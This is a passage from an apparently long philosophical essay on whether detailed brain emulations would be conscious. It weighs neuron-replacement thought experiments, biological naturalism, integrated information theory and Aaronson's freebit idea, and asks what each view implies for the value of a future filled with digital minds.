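Some philosophers think that vague words have precise boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, one replacement must end the experience. Mogensen thinks even this is less strange than it sounds, and compares it to writing "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the brain process that carries an experience might degrade while the experience continues to present a bright, noisy game, until the process can't carry any experience.

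The case is harder if the surgeon starts with all the neurons that handle vision. Joe would presumably lose his sight, keep his hearing, and not notice, which brings back the original problem. To avoid this, Mogensen must assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a single whole. If so, Joe's hearing can't continue by itself in the biological part of his brain. Either he has the whole experience, including sight, or he has none of it, or there is no definite answer. Chalmers accepts a form of this holism himself, with some caveats.

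Mogensen is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but wavers on the holism. He claims to have exposed weaknesses in the argument, not to have refuted it. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also deny that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. It is hard to imagine what it would mean for there to be no fact about whether you are in pain. Mogensen replies that life evolved from single cells by small steps, and that it is also hard to believe in a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one.

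The replacement argument therefore can't rule out the biological view. But it does show that people who hold that view must accept that consciousness can be borderline, that it can vanish suddenly, or that rational people can be profoundly deceived about their own minds. Functionalists must accept that a suitable arrangement of water pipes could feel pain. Both views have odd consequences, which is a reason not to be nearly certain of either.

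### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

The thought experiment assumes that the surgeon has chips that do everything neurons do. Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, and in related talks, that there could be no such chips. The philosopher Robert Long quotes him at length in *Digital people* (2022). According to Godfrey-Smith, the thought experiment comes from a time when people saw neurons as switches that did little except fire and affect whether other neurons fired. Real neurons also respond to blood flow, change as genes inside them turn on and off, and help small molecules spread through the brain. He calls a chip that did all this in a living brain without altering the person's behaviour "more of a fantasy".

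If he is right, Joe doesn't behave like you. Joe acts more and more strangely as the chips go in, and it would be no surprise if his experience changed too, so the puzzle about the rational person who fails to notice the change doesn't arise.

Godfrey-Smith allows that something non-biological might be conscious if it did everything living tissue does, so he isn't claiming that tissue has a special ingredient. But he objects that the usual candidates wouldn't do all the same things. Long calls this a fine-grained functionalism, because organisation still matters, down to the level of chemistry.

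A defender can point out that neurons don't respond in exactly the same way twice, so a chip doesn't have to be perfect if its errors are smaller than the variation the brain already tolerates. This is a good reply if a neuron has only one function, but if it has dozens, the chip has to stay within the tolerance for all of them, including slow changes that might take weeks to affect behaviour. At some point the chip needs its own stock of chemicals and machinery for releasing them, and starts to resemble an artificial cell.

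Another of Chalmers's answers is that if silicon can't match what a neuron does, then no silicon brain has the same organisation as yours, so his principle doesn't apply to it. This defends the principle, but it doesn't tell someone about to upload whether the machine that engineers can actually build would be conscious.

Mogensen cites a narrower criticism by the philosopher Rosa Cao. Even if an all-silicon brain could have the right organisation, it might be impossible to get neurons and silicon parts to work together in the same head. Then you and Robot could both exist but Joe couldn't. Chalmers would say that this is a technical obstacle with no bearing on the principle. Gradual replacement could surely connect some pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary for organisation to determine experience only in those systems.

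The dispute has continued among people who worry about digital minds. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, writes that the idea of such neurons was once a main reason for his concern about digital consciousness, but that he has given it up because it doesn't hold up under scrutiny. Giving up the idea removes a reason to think computers would have experience, though it needn't make someone confident that they lack it.

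### From chips to software

Even if the surgeon's chips work, Robot isn't an emulation. Each of Robot's chips does the work of one neuron, and all the chips run at once. An emulation is a program, run by a processor that calculates what one simulated neuron does, stores the result in memory, and goes on to the next. The processor might handle thousands of your neurons and then thousands of your neighbour's, so there may be no part of the machine that corresponds to a particular neuron for more than a moment.

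Karnofsky doesn't address this difference in his FAQ on Cold Takes. In his version of the thought experiment, someone replaces all his neurons with digital ones, removes the connected set from his head, and feeds it the same signals as before. He calls the result a simulation of his brain running on a computer, but a set of connected digital neurons isn't yet a program running on shared hardware.

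A defender needs a second series of small changes, from Robot to the program, to close the gap. Chalmers provides most of it in *Mind Uploading*, where he describes tiny robots that each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it. The robots might leave only receivers and transmitters in the skull while a computer elsewhere does the processing, though each neuron could still have its own processor.

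The remaining step comes from the 1995 paper, in which Chalmers replaces neurons with tiny people. The people gradually "double up". One of them takes over a neighbour's job and keeps written notes on the state of both neurons, then takes over a third and a fourth. In the end, a single person runs the whole brain by reading and updating an enormous pile of notes. This is very like a processor working through a computer's memory. (Any experience would belong to the whole system. The person with the notes wouldn't feel your headache.)

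After each merger the outputs are the same as before, so the experience has either vanished suddenly, faded while the system still reports that nothing has changed, or persisted. If the first two were implausible for chips, they look implausible here too.

The argument is weaker at this stage, however. Chalmers says that experience will survive if the causal organisation does, and people can reasonably doubt that the organisation survives here. In a brain, one neuron acts on the next, whereas here somebody has to read one note and then change another. A functionalist can say that the note-keeper is just a link in the chain of causes, like a postal worker who delivers a letter that makes someone angry. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how the physical parts themselves interact, as integrated information theory holds, will say that the mergers destroyed the interactions it depends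 on.

Such a critic can also answer the puzzle about mistaken people. If beliefs need the same physical interactions as experiences do, the mergers remove both together, so by the time the experience has gone, nobody is left who believes it is still there.

### Karnofsky's argument from parity

In his second argument, Karnofsky imagines talking to a detailed digital copy of himself. The copy says it is conscious, and it still says so after he proves to it that it is running on a computer, as Karnofsky would if somebody proved the same thing to him. He asks what rational basis he could have for thinking the copy wrong, since it reasons just as he does and has access to the same facts.

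In the FAQ on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that whatever else consciousness is, it causes people to say they are conscious. The pattern of information processing in his brain causes his own statements, and the material makes no difference to that. A computer with the same pattern would have as much reason to think itself conscious as he has. This argument relies on more than what the copy says. A recording of Karnofsky could also say "I'm conscious", but it wouldn't have reached that conclusion by his reasoning.

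The obvious reply is that Karnofsky's experience is evidence that the copy may lack. When he burns his hand, his evidence includes the pain itself as well as the signals. Saying that the copy has "access to all the same facts" assumes that it has the pain too.

Karnofsky can answer that the extra evidence doesn't affect the conclusion. If the copy reaches the same conclusion by the same steps without feeling anything, then his own feelings apparently played no part in convincing him. That is uncomfortable to believe about your own pain, and it is the strongest point in the argument's favour.

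But defenders of the biological view can answer this argument. Suppose a surgeon gives a woman an artificial heart that produces a perfectly natural pulse, and never tells her. She feels the pulse and concludes, by the same reasoning you would use, that she has a living heart. Her conclusion is false because an artificial heart causes her pulse. Your living heart still helps cause your belief that you have one. Similarly, a process in living tissue might be your pain and cause you to say "Ow!", while a different process in the copy has the same effects without being pain.

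The analogy is imperfect because the woman could see her mistake on an X-ray and would then change her mind, whereas nothing would change the copy's mind, or yours. If you learned tonight that you had been an emulation all along, you would conclude that emulations can be conscious, not that you had never felt anything. If you are conscious, you would be right. But a zombie emulation would say the same thing, so an outside observer can't use the thought experiment to determine whether a given emulation is conscious.

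### Long's assessment

Long takes Godfrey-Smith's objection seriously and concludes that the replacement argument gives Karnofsky little support. He thinks the parity argument is stronger. A computer can model a neuron in as much detail as necessary, along with the blood flow, supporting cells and drifting molecules, even if no one can ever build a silicon part that fits into a living brain and does everything a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith himself accepts that a system built from scratch might simulate these activities.

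In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an extreme case in which a computer would use the equations of quantum mechanics to track every elementary particle in the brain. He called this unrealistic, but as Long says, it suggests that at some level of detail a simulation would leave out nothing relevant. That simulation would, almost by definition, be functionally equivalent to the brain, and Long thinks it probably follows that its consciousness would be equivalent too.

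He admits that it is hard to see how a gradual series of changes could lead from a living brain to such a simulation. This difficulty matters more than he suggests. A perfect simulation of a storm doesn't make the computer wet, so a perfect simulation of a brain needn't have everything that the brain has. Chalmers raises this example himself and answers that consciousness is less like being wet than like being a computer, since a simulated computer really does compute. But he relies on the replacement argument to support that comparison. If Godfrey-Smith has defeated the replacement argument, another argument has to show that consciousness survives simulation, and the parity argument has trouble doing so alone. Long's conclusion is reasonable for somebody who already leans towards functionalism, but it gives a defender of the biological view much less reason to change sides.

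Karnofsky expects most philosophers of mind who are physicalists to agree with him about detailed simulations. He cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers accepted physicalism and 27.1% rejected it, but he says that his claim about what physicalists think of simulations is only his impression of the field. Block shows that a physicalist need not share Karnofsky's view.

### Would happy emulations be happy?

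A future full of conscious emulations could still be terrible if their experiences didn't match their reports. An emulation might say it was enjoying the sunset while feeling something different. The replacement argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows at most that Robot feels something.

Chalmers has a further argument for this case. Suppose that your silicon duplicate sees blue where you see red, and that we turn your brain into the duplicate's by replacing a tenth of it at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of these steps must make a noticeable difference. Now suppose that the chips from that step are installed in your head as a backup, with a switch between them and the neurons they would replace. Each time you flip the switch, your experience of the apple on your desk changes from red to blue or back again. But because the backup does exactly what the neurons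 did, you notice nothing, even if you stare at the apple while flipping the switch repeatedly.

In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's faded experience, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers has since come to think the argument about Joe is stronger. The example uses colours, but the same argument works with pleasure and pain. Flipping the switch would take you from delight to agony while you went on smiling and thinking about dinner. If that can't happen, an emulation with the right organisation is happy when it sincerely says it is. The problems about chips and software apply to this argument too.

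Chalmers's circuit-swapping argument also leaves a small gap that could matter for Hanson's ems, many of which run much faster than a human brain. You can't swap circuits between systems that run at different speeds. Chalmers suggests slowing the faster one down first, but the change of speed might itself alter the experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to have that effect when nothing else does.

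### What this means for the scenario

If functionalists are right, w is 1 for a sufficiently faithful emulation living a life as good as a biological one. A galaxy filled with such emulations would then have about as much value as it appears to, and people who refused to upload for fear of becoming zombies would give up nearly all the lives that could ever exist.

Even if a faithful emulation would be conscious, a digital future could still lose most of its value if its emulations were too crude. According to functionalism, the right organisation is enough for consciousness, but a crude emulation may not have that organisation. Engineers might find, for example, that a small program can replace a million simulated neurons and give nearly the same outputs. The replacement argument is weaker in this case than it is for single neurons. One neuron is too small to contain a belief or a pain, so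 when it is swapped, the rest of the mind is still there to notice, or fail to notice, any change. A program that replaces a large region might remove an experience along with whatever would have noticed its absence.

Engineers would have a motive to do this. If Godfrey-Smith is right about how much of the biology matters, a conscious emulation may need to simulate a great deal of chemistry, which Long expects to take a lot of computing power. Long speculates that people would leave most economic work to AI systems that don't resemble human minds, which would do it more cheaply. The same pressure to cut costs would favour whichever version of an emulated person is cheapest to run. If the cheapest version that can do the job is too coarse to feel anything, a civilisation could lose nearly all its value even though functionalism is true and conscious emulations are possible.

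## The view that running a brain model on a computer would not produce experience

A functionalist would try to fix a zombie emulation by modeling the brain in more detail. Other people think that no amount of detail would produce experience if the model runs on an ordinary computer. They can accept that an emulation might talk, joke and grieve exactly as the original person would, but they doubt that it would feel anything.

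People who hold this view disagree about why. On the biological view, experience depends on something that living tissue does and a program can only simulate. Integrated information theory ties experience to how a system's physical parts act on one another, whether or not they are alive, so a silicon brain might be conscious even though an emulation of the same brain isn't. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has explored the idea that a mind that can be copied and rewound exactly may differ morally from a brain that can't.

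### Simulated rain

Searle wrote in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn anything down, and asked why anyone should expect a simulated mind to understand anything.

Searle applied the point to copies of brains by imagining a man who operates a system of water pipes, with a valve for every connection between neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man opens and closes the valves according to a program, and correct Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. The pipes reproduce the pattern in which the neurons fire, but in his view they lack the brain's power to cause mental states, much as a perfect record of a stomach's contractions cannot digest food.

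Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes more carefully between simulating a process and implementing it. Simulating a process means describing it as a computation and running that computation, while implementing it means building something that goes through the process itself at the right level of detail. The limiting case of an implementation is a physical duplicate. An implementation of whatever produces consciousness would be conscious by definition, but a simulation would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth applies this distinction to uploading and concludes that anyone who expects an emulation, however detailed, to be conscious has already assumed that computation is enough.

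Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really does compute, which shows that a simulation of something can be a real instance of it. Seth accepts this, and says that computers do play a version of chess, because playing chess is a matter of what a system does. So the example of simulated rain can't settle by itself whether a simulated brain would feel pain. We would first need to know whether pain, like chess and unlike rain, is a matter of what a system does.

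Some functionalists add that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth rightly answers that this assumes the simulated person can feel. But the fact that simulated rain leaves the computer room dry doesn't support his view either. It shows that simulated rain has no effect outside the simulation, and nobody claims that people outside would feel an emulation's headache.

Searle also argued that computation depends on an observer. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 because engineers chose to read it that way. A headache hurts however anyone reads it, so he concluded that it can't just be a computation. A functionalist can reply that only the labels depend on us, because changing one voltage changes the voltages that follow, whatever we call them.

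This reply still requires functionalists to say which descriptions of a system count. Seth reports an argument by Derek Shiller that if we may divide things into parts however we like, a bucket of water will briefly match the organisation of a brain. Shiller proposes counting only parts that play their roles through their own causal powers. He thinks current artificial neural networks fail that test and that it may be hard for other non-biological systems to pass. Functionalists who accept his proposal must therefore consider a system's hardware when judging whether it is conscious.

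### Rhythms in living cells

*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* objects that defenders of the biological view don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it should matter. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) proposes a fairly specific property.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of activity in a brain. Neurons fire and send chemicals across the gaps to their neighbours, which makes them a network. There are also slower electrical rhythms that spread across large regions as charged particles move back and forth through the membranes of billions of cells. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these rhythms. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms, but he argues that the two are partly distinct.

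Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are a by-product. Pendulum clocks also synchronise with each other, and nobody thinks that clocks have minds. Godfrey-Smith admits that the evidence for a larger role is incomplete. Different rhythms accompany sleep, anaesthesia and attention in people, and similar associations turn up in flies, bees and octopuses. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could work out which object a fly was attending to from its brain rhythms. When they used a reward circuit to switch its attention to a duller object, the rhythms changed too, but this is still a correlation. The memory studies he cites go further, because the researchers altered the rhythm itself. When they used an electrical device on the scalp to bring a slow rhythm into closer synchrony, people did better at memory tasks.

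A rhythm could improve memory without making anyone feel anything, so none of this directly concerns experience. His more speculative argument starts from the observation that your experience at any moment includes your mood, background sounds, your energy level and how your body feels, as well as whatever you are attending to. Large rhythms that many influences adjust at once seem to him to have the right structure to explain this combination.

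Godfrey-Smith argues that programming the rhythms into the emulation wouldn't be enough, because a computer could calculate what the rhythms would do but wouldn't have them. He thinks the network of firing neurons is easier to transfer to a computer, because the hardware can give it some physical reality.

That contrast looks weak for an emulation. On a shared processor, simulated firings and simulated rhythms are both numbers in memory, and both influence what the emulation does next. A functionalist will ask why a number can stand in for a firing but not for a rhythm. Godfrey-Smith could answer that it can stand in for neither, but then his objection applies to any simulation of a brain, and the rhythms are only an example.

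Seth gives other examples of how difficult it is to separate a brain's work from its chemistry. Nitric oxide carries signals by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A chip has no such by-products to trigger that firing. These problems are serious for putting chips into a living brain but less serious for an emulation, which can track the simulated level of by-products and make a neuron fire when it gets too high.

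Even in silicon, function can depend on physical details. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components sat relative to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Copying the circuit diagram to another machine would not have reproduced the function, but you could still have simulated the chip, its power supply and the room.

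Block accepts that conscious states have functional roles but thinks that what fills those roles may matter as well. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the biological mechanisms that carry them out, and argues that our criteria for consciousness conflict. Simple animals compute much less than sophisticated machines, so they are the weaker candidates if the computations matter but the stronger ones if the mechanisms do. Block argues that mainstream theories have mostly ignored the possibility that a particular mechanism is necessary, though he doesn't claim to know which one.

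### Staying alive

Seth also has a positive argument, which *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls probably the most developed case for the biological view. He holds that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

Seth's argument starts with the theory of perception he favours, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions when they fail. On this theory, what you see is the brain's best guess about what is out there. The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to keep things like blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth connects these guesses to moods and emotions, which feel good or bad depending on how well things are going for the organism.

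The same struggle to stay alive goes on in every cell. Cells continually rebuild themselves and maintain their boundaries, which no ordinary computer does. To join the two levels, Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that treats staying alive as avoiding improbable states. The surprise of a sensory state *s* is

surprise = −log *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of that state for a creature of that kind. A human with a body temperature of 43°C is in a very surprising state and won't be in it for long. The creature can't measure surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. Under certain assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing the errors in its predictions. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception are therefore, in some physical sense, the same process, and that you can't lift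 the perceiving part out of the living body and run it elsewhere.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the conclusion but rejects this argument for it. A male funnel-web spider can stay in his den for years, ambushing whatever walks past. Leaving exposes him to surprises, but no female will come to him, so a male that always minimised surprise would have no offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once and never find out whether they chose the right moment. In both cases the animal acts to achieve something, and accurate prediction is at most a means to that.

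His criticism is a bigger problem for the free energy principle than for the biological view, which doesn't need the principle. But without it, Seth loses his main way of connecting cells to experience. He can still point out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive, though this is weak evidence because all of those things also evolved on Earth.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has published Seth's article with fifty commentaries and his response. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* questions whether anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of, because evolved and engineered material can be combined and very simple systems have unexpected abilities. *Computation & Consciousness*, a separate reply to Seth and Godfrey-Smith,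 argues that their case depends on an ambiguity in the word "computation". Seth does use the word mainly for what ordinary digital computers do, and he allows that consciousness might be another kind of computation that only certain materials can carry out.

Seth is less dogmatic than his critics sometimes suggest. He calls his own a minority view and says he might be wrong altogether.

### Why integrated information theory ignores the program

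The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory from the idea that an experience is a single whole. You see a room as one scene, not as a left half and a separate right half. According to the theory, a conscious system must likewise be a physical whole, with parts that affect one another so thoroughly that you couldn't divide it without losing something. Φ (phi) measures how much you would lose.

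Two lamps wired to copy each other illustrate the idea. Each can be on or off, and at every tick it switches to the state the other was in. If the left lamp is on and the right one is off, they swap states at the next tick. If the wire from left to right is cut, so that the right lamp switches at random, the pair's present state no longer fixes its next one. The same happens if the other wire is cut. Since every cut makes a difference, the pair counts as a whole.

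If each lamp instead stays as it is, the present state still fixes the next one, but separating the lamps changes nothing. Φ is therefore zero, and there are just two separate lamps. Φ is also zero if the left lamp controls the right but the right has no effect on the left, because separating them in the right-to-left direction changes nothing. This is why, on the theory, a network in which signals only travel forwards has no consciousness, however clever it is.

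For a larger system, Φ is the damage done by the least damaging cut. Among overlapping groups of parts, only the group with the highest Φ counts as a conscious being. So your whole brain and your brain minus one neuron don't count as two separate beings.

A computer can simulate the lamps that swap states. It stores their states in two memory cells, copies the first value to a spare cell, moves the second value into the first cell, then moves the spare value into the second. The simulated lamps have swapped, but the memory cells have no wire between them. Each keeps its value until the control circuits overwrite it, and those circuits would do the same if the computer were running a spreadsheet. Under the theory, experience depends on how the physical parts affect one another, which the program barely changes.

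*What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, says that a computer would probably break up into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the theory implies this even for a computer running a flawless simulation of a human brain.

In *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and colleagues applied the theory's rules to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer with a stored program that simulated the other exactly enough to be functionally equivalent to it. They found that the computer didn't reproduce the causal structure of the system it was simulating. Under the theory, two systems could therefore do the same thing without having the same experience, whatever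 function the simulated system performed. Findlay and colleagues argue that a computer could likewise reproduce everything a person does, perhaps by simulating each neuron, without reproducing the person's experience.

The analysis derives what the theory implies for computers without establishing that the theory is true. It does show that a more sophisticated program on the same machine would still not meet the theory's requirements for experience.

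### Objections to the theory

One reason to take the theory seriously is that it offers an explanation for why people can lose the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, and remain conscious. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's wiring, which consists largely of separate modules that interact little. A theory based on the number of neurons or the amount of processing would have trouble explaining it.

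The theory also gives high scores to things that hardly anyone thinks are conscious. Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, regular grid of very simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing of interest. In a reply called *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and he thought our intuitions about grids were no guide. His position is consistent, but people who accept a conscious grid can't easily appeal to intuition to deny that a talking, grieving emulation is conscious.

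Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a different problem in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Suppose a network with feedback has a thousand units and runs for a thousand steps. You can replace it with a chain of a thousand layers, each computing one step, in which signals only go forwards. The chain needs a million units but gives exactly the same outputs, and its Φ is zero. Everything a person tells an experimenter is an output, so no experiment that relies on what people say or do could distinguish the network, which is conscious according to the theory, from the chain, which is not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or untestable.

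Defenders can answer that we test the theory on ourselves. We know we're conscious, so we can find out which features of our brains go with experience and then extend the result to machines. Scientists do the same with stars they will never visit, but they usually rely on physical laws that people have tested in many other ways.

The unfolding argument may also be a problem for some functionalists. Chalmers's principle is about a system's internal organisation, and he doesn't claim that the right outputs guarantee consciousness. The chain is organised differently from the network, so a functionalist of his kind might also deny that the chain is conscious and would then face the same complaint about testing.

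Researchers also can't calculate the exact Φ of a human brain by checking every way to divide its parts into two groups, so tests on people have to rely on substitutes. A system with *n* parts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions. For the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, that is about 4 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Functionalists mainly reply by applying Karnofsky's parity argument to Tononi, the theory's author. Tononi starts from the certainty that his experience exists. An emulation of him would express the same certainty and write the same papers, including those in which he argues that emulations aren't conscious.

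### Artificial doesn't have to mean digital

People who hold this view doubt that running a program is enough to produce experience, but hardly any of them think that only natural brains can be conscious. Searle, for example, thought it an open question whether a different chemistry could produce a mind. Descriptions of the scenario often obscure this distinction by treating "digital" and "artificial" as the same thing, though an artificial brain needn't be a program.

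Engineers already build neuromorphic chips, which have circuits modelled on neurons. In a brain made this way, each neuron could have its own physical circuit, with its own connections to the others. This is how the different positions would treat it and some alternatives:

| Hardware | Godfrey-Smith | Seth | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer running an emulation | Not conscious | Probably not conscious | Not conscious |
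| Physical circuit for every neuron, wired like a brain | Probably lacks the right rhythms | More plausible than an ordinary computer | Conscious, if the causal structure is right |
| Circuits with membrane-like parts and rhythms of their own | Possibly conscious, even if not fully alive | More plausible still, but may need to be alive | Conscious, if the causal structure is right |
| Artificial living system | Possibly conscious | Possibly conscious, even without carbon | Conscious, if the causal structure is right |

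*What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense that we are. So if integrated information theory is true, a galaxy of emulations would contain no experience, though a galaxy of such silicon brains could.

How much of the lost value such hardware could restore depends partly on how many silicon brains the Solar System could support. If each ran on the 20 watts that Newberry assumed for a digital person, the Sun's entire output would power about 2 × 10²⁵ of them, about twice as many as the emulations Bostrom's figures allow for each star. At a kilogram each, they would weigh more than three times as much as the Earth, so material might be a tighter limit than sunlight. But even a hundredth of that number would be about ten thousand times the biological population that the Solar System could hold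 in Newberry's scenario.

A civilisation that accepts the theory therefore need not stay biological, but it should build different machines. These would be less convenient than emulations. An emulation can share a processor with thousands of others, and its owner can pause it, save it or move it to any free computer, whereas a silicon brain always needs its own hardware. If both do the same work, the emulation, which feels nothing according to the theory, is probably cheaper.

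On the biological view, the prospects for artificial minds that have experience and can live in space depend on which biological property experience requires. If it is electrical rhythm, engineers might one day build it into a machine tough enough for space. If it is metabolism, the artificial minds would have to feed and rebuild themselves, and they might need many of the things that make planets better than vacuum for biological people. The gain over a future of biological people could then be fairly small.

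Seth argues that people who hope to upload their minds contradict themselves. If a simple network captures everything that matters about a brain, they can reasonably expect a computer to reproduce the mind. But the more biological detail they think they need, the more reason they have to suspect that something other than computation matters. This argument has some force, but it doesn't establish a contradiction. They might want the extra detail because the computation itself is complicated, just as an accurate weather forecast needs more than the average temperature.

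### Minds that nobody could copy

If you save the complete state of any ordinary digital emulation, you can make a perfect copy, run it again from the same moment, and watch it make the same choices. Nobody can do this with a person, and in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether physics might prevent anyone from ever doing so.

If there is a limit on how completely a brain can be scanned, it comes from quantum mechanics. By the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details in a brain are amplified enough to affect which neurons fire, a scanner might be unable to read everything relevant without destroying the brain. In one version of this idea, which Aaronson calls the "freebit picture", some of those details trace back to the initial state of the universe, so nobody could assign reliable probabilities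 to them.

To be free in Aaronson's sense, a system must be unpredictable even in terms of probabilities. A radioactive atom isn't free, because physics gives exact odds for its decay. He suspects that the weather isn't either, since forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. So adding a random-number generator to an emulation wouldn't make it free. Locking the emulation's file wouldn't either, because his test is how well the laws of physics allow a system to be predicted without destroying it, regardless of what anyone is permitted to do.

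Perhaps part of what makes a person's life matter is that it happens only once. Killing a person destroys something that nobody can bring back. If someone deletes an emulation but has a backup from that morning, only a few hours of memories are lost, and feeding the backup the same inputs would recreate even those.

This view gives a much weaker reason than the others to fear that a digital future would have almost no value. A copyable being might still feel pain, and its pain might matter as much as a human's. If copyability affects only how bad it is to delete someone, the value *w* of a happy emulated life could remain close to 1. It would fall to zero only if copyable minds had no experience or no moral standing, which is a bolder claim. Aaronson says he remains sceptical even of the physics behind it, known as the freebit picture, and tries to show only that it is sensible and that experiments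 could refute it.

A functionalist has a good reply to the moral suggestion. Suppose someone invents a perfect brain scanner and uses it on you while you sleep, and you wake up with a headache. It is hard to believe that the headache matters less because a scan of your brain now exists. The headache is bad because of how it feels, and that doesn't depend on whether other people's machines can copy you.

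The suggestion also allows for artificial minds. A machine that amplified unknowable quantum details, as a brain might, would be just as hard to copy, even if it contained no living cells. Only things that could be copied perfectly would lose moral standing, including ordinary computers and perhaps people, if brains turn out to be copyable.

Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that would pass for a person. If the physical limits are real, a scan could miss relevant details and still produce a convincing mind, but that mind might not be the volunteer's. On the total view, this wouldn't reduce the value of the future if the new mind had a good life, though the volunteer might see it as a loss.

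### What evidence could decide

Aaronson's question is the easiest to test in principle, though nobody is close to doing so. The freebit picture would be false if researchers could scan a living brain and then estimate the probabilities of its behaviour as reliably as they can for a computer with a random-number generator.

For the biological view, Seth points to measures of whether a level of description is closed, meaning that knowing finer details wouldn't improve predictions at that level. Properly working computers are closed by design, so you can predict what a program will do without knowing about individual transistors. If measurements showed that networks of neurons were also closed, the idea that the brain's chemistry is just machinery for running a mind would be much more plausible. If they weren't closed, emulations would need more detail, but that wouldn't show that a detailed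 simulation lacks experience.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported an experiment in people that tested predictions of integrated information theory and a rival, global workspace theory. Supporters of each theory had agreed the predictions in advance. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as someone was seeing an image, and the experiment didn't find this. Important predictions of global workspace theory also failed. Integrated information theory also makes the more unusual prediction that switching off neurons that were already silent would change a person's experience, because silent neurons that could have fired are still part of the causal structure. A functionalist would expect no change as long as the pattern of firing stayed the same.

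But the person couldn't tell anyone, because if the firing really stayed the same, so would everything they said. For the same reason, no one could show that a biological property matters to experience apart from its effects on firing. If researchers discover that rhythms or chemicals affect what people report, a functionalist will add those effects to the emulation.

Partial brain implants might provide better evidence, though mostly if patients reported a change in their experience. If patients whose implants reproduced the firing of the lost neurons said that colours looked dull or that pain felt less unpleasant, we would learn that the implants had left out something important. Reports that everything was normal would encourage functionalists, but Block could still answer that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

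## Views on which less would be lost

Even if the doubters are right that no emulation feels anything, the conclusion that a galaxy full of them is nearly worthless still depends on the experience requirement and the total view. Many philosophers reject one or the other.

### Agents without experience

Shelly Kagan thinks a being can count morally for its own sake either by feeling pleasure and pain or by setting goals and pursuing them. A zombie emulation would easily qualify in the second way, since it applies for jobs, practises the piano, and tries to make up with its brother after they fall out.

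Delon argues for this in *Agential value*. He accepts the usual link between moral status and welfare, so a being matters for its own sake only if things can go well or badly for it. But he denies that this requires feeling. An event can be good for a being with aims because it advances those aims, or because it involves the being in planning, exploring or playing.

A defender of the experience requirement will ask what it means for success to be "good for" an emulation. A heat-seeking missile has something like an aim, and nobody thinks that hitting the target is good for the missile. An emulation's aims are much richer, since it can reflect on them and give them up, but it isn't clear why that should make achieving them matter to a being with no point of view.

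In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Mogensen avoids this problem by separating moral standing from welfare. Some of our duties to people don't aim at their good. For example, it's wrong to slip meat into your vegan housemate's stew, even if she needs the protein. Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, who weighs reasons well and acts on her judgements, but has no emotions, pleasures or pains. He thinks nothing can benefit or harm her, because nothing can be good for you if it leaves you emotionally indifferent. It would still be wrong to kill Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry.

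But Artemis might be conscious in the way that someone calmly working through a proof is. Mogensen doesn't settle whether an agent with no experience at all would have the same standing. He worries that denying it is a kind of prejudice, because the same interference would then wrong one agent and not another with identical plans. He also suspects, though, that autonomy may require consciousness. People with blindsight can often guess correctly what is in a part of their visual field where they have no visual experience, but their guesses don't seem to have the justification that seeing would provide. If all our basic beliefs are justified by how things consciously seem, a zombie emulation has no justified beliefs and may not be rational enough to govern itself.

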